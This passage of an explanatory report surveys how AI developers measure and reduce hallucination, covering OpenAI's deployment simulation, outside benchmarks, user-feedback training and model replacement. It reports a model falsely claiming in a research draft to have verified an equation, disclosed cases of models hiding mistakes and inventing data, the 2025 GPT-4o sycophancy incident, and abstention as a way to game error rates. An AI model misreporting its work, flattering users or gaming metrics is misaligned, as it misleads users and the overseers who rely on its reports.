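The gains were very large on tests that resembled the training tasks but much smaller on AbstentionBench, a benchmark from outside researchers that covers many other reasons to abstain. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the experiments in which training on errors helped most with similar errors.

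### Errors in ordinary use

Flagged conversations are unusually difficult, and they leave out errors that users believed. For GPT-5, OpenAI also graded answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims with errors was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. The share of answers with at least one major error was 44% and 78% lower in the same two comparisons.

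For later models, OpenAI has used a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the final answer, and uses another model to label problems such as fabricated facts. This covers conversations that nobody flagged, but the labels are less reliable. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI thought this might be an artifact, because removing identifying details from a conversation can apparently make a true statement look invented.

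The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give 10% fewer answers that concealed uncertainty than GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer that misrepresented completed work. To test the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations. The simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.5, so small predicted changes are uncertain, although comparing two simulations removes some of that error.

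OpenAI also describes individual cases. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, and set out how it would report future incidents. These cases show what kinds of errors monitoring can catch, but there are too few to show whether errors are becoming rarer.

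### Other developers and outside tests

Anthropic and Google have reported results mainly on questions written for testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes results on hard factual questions and questions with false premises. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives an accuracy of 72% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Such tests are easier for outsiders to repeat than OpenAI's, but they do not measure whether a new model repeats errors that users caught in an earlier one.

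Outside tests can at least show whether models have improved on questions that their developers did not choose. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health, and models had to answer from memory. The best model's net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero by giving more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads version 1.1 with a score of 67. The exact gain is uncertain because the version changed, but the gain is too large to come only from more cautious guessing, since a model that refuses every question scores zero.

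The ranking's hallucination rate is a poorer guide to progress because a model can lower it just by declining to answer more often. Training mainly to avoid flagged errors could have this effect without adding any knowledge. Declining more often would also improve results on OpenAI's flagged-conversation test, because a response that makes no claims can't contain false ones.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conditions closer to how people use assistants. It starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and continues each one with follow-up questions. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and a grader checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. In the original tests, from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best but still hallucinated about 30% of the time. A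 model can pass the existence check by citing a real precedent and still misstate what the court decided.

These scores predate every model in the table of flagged-conversation results, so they are not evidence for or against OpenAI's reported gains. They do show that conversations with follow-up questions and citations were much harder than short questions, even for a model that could search the web. A developer would learn more by testing corrections in conversations like these than by asking the model the flagged question once.

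Users' impressions sometimes contradict official results. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucinations despite its high benchmark scores. One prominent user dismissed the model as basically unusable eight minutes after its launch. Complaints this early justify testing, but they do not establish an error rate.

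### When user approval becomes a training signal

The idea of training a public assistant on its users' reactions dates back to at least August 2022, when Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could mark the message as off-topic, nonsensical, rude or spam-like, or choose "something else". None of the named reasons was that the message was false, so the feedback was poorly suited to reducing hallucination.

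Meta's researchers later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from people who had agreed to share them. People preferred it to the original, and it gave safer answers in difficult conversations. The researchers also had to deal with users who were deliberately hostile or gave misleading feedback. The project showed that a company could use public feedback to improve a chatbot, but general preference is a weak guide to factual accuracy.

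Training a model for user approval can undermine its accuracy, as OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that this reward and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

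OpenAI released the new version after offline evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The thumbs data was one of several changes, so the incident does not prove that the data alone caused the flattery.

Flattery and hallucination are different faults, but rewarding a model for answers that users approve of can encourage both. For example, a lawyer who hopes for a favorable precedent may well approve of an answer that cites *Ostrander*.

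OpenAI's repair is also one of the clearest published examples of a company using post-training to reduce a fault it had detected. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users, which shows that the improvement was not confined to a prepared test.

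Factual errors are harder to correct this way than flattery. A grader can often recognize flattery from the conversation alone, but has to look up a court case to check that it exists. A single training signal may also correct a general habit of flattery more easily than thousands of unrelated false beliefs.

One part of GPT-5, the router, learned continuously from use. It decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trained it on signals such as users switching models and the measured correctness of answers. A better router can reduce errors by sending hard questions to the stronger model, but this does not correct anything either model has learned.

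### What happens when a company replaces the model

Corrections trained into a model's weights are lost when the model is replaced, unless the developer carries them over to the next model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November, which are 77, 56 and 75 days apart. ChatGPT's default model changed almost as often. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant on 5 May, and paid users could keep using the older model for only three more months. GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August.

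Whether a correction survives depends on how the company builds the replacement model. If it trains the existing weights further, the correction may survive, though it can fade in the way Wen and Zhang measured. For example, if each update preserved 80% of earlier corrections, about half would remain after three updates. If the company pre-trains a new model from scratch, the model will have the correction only if its training data contains the right information or the company teaches it again.

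A developer can do that if it has kept the error data. OpenAI clearly keeps some flagged conversations, since it tests new models on them. But reusing old preference pairs unchanged may work poorly, because the old model wrote the answers. Gu and colleagues found that preference pairs helped much less when a different model had written the answers. It is probably better to save the question, the user's flag and the evidence, then have the new model answer the question. If the new model still makes the error, the developer can build a new training example from its answer, and if not, the developer can keep the question as a test.

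Corrections in the context carry over to a new model more easily. In May 2026, OpenAI let users of all ChatGPT models see which saved memories and past chats had shaped a personalized answer, and delete or correct them. A lawyer's note that *Ostrander* does not exist could therefore remain available after ChatGPT switched models, but only to that lawyer.
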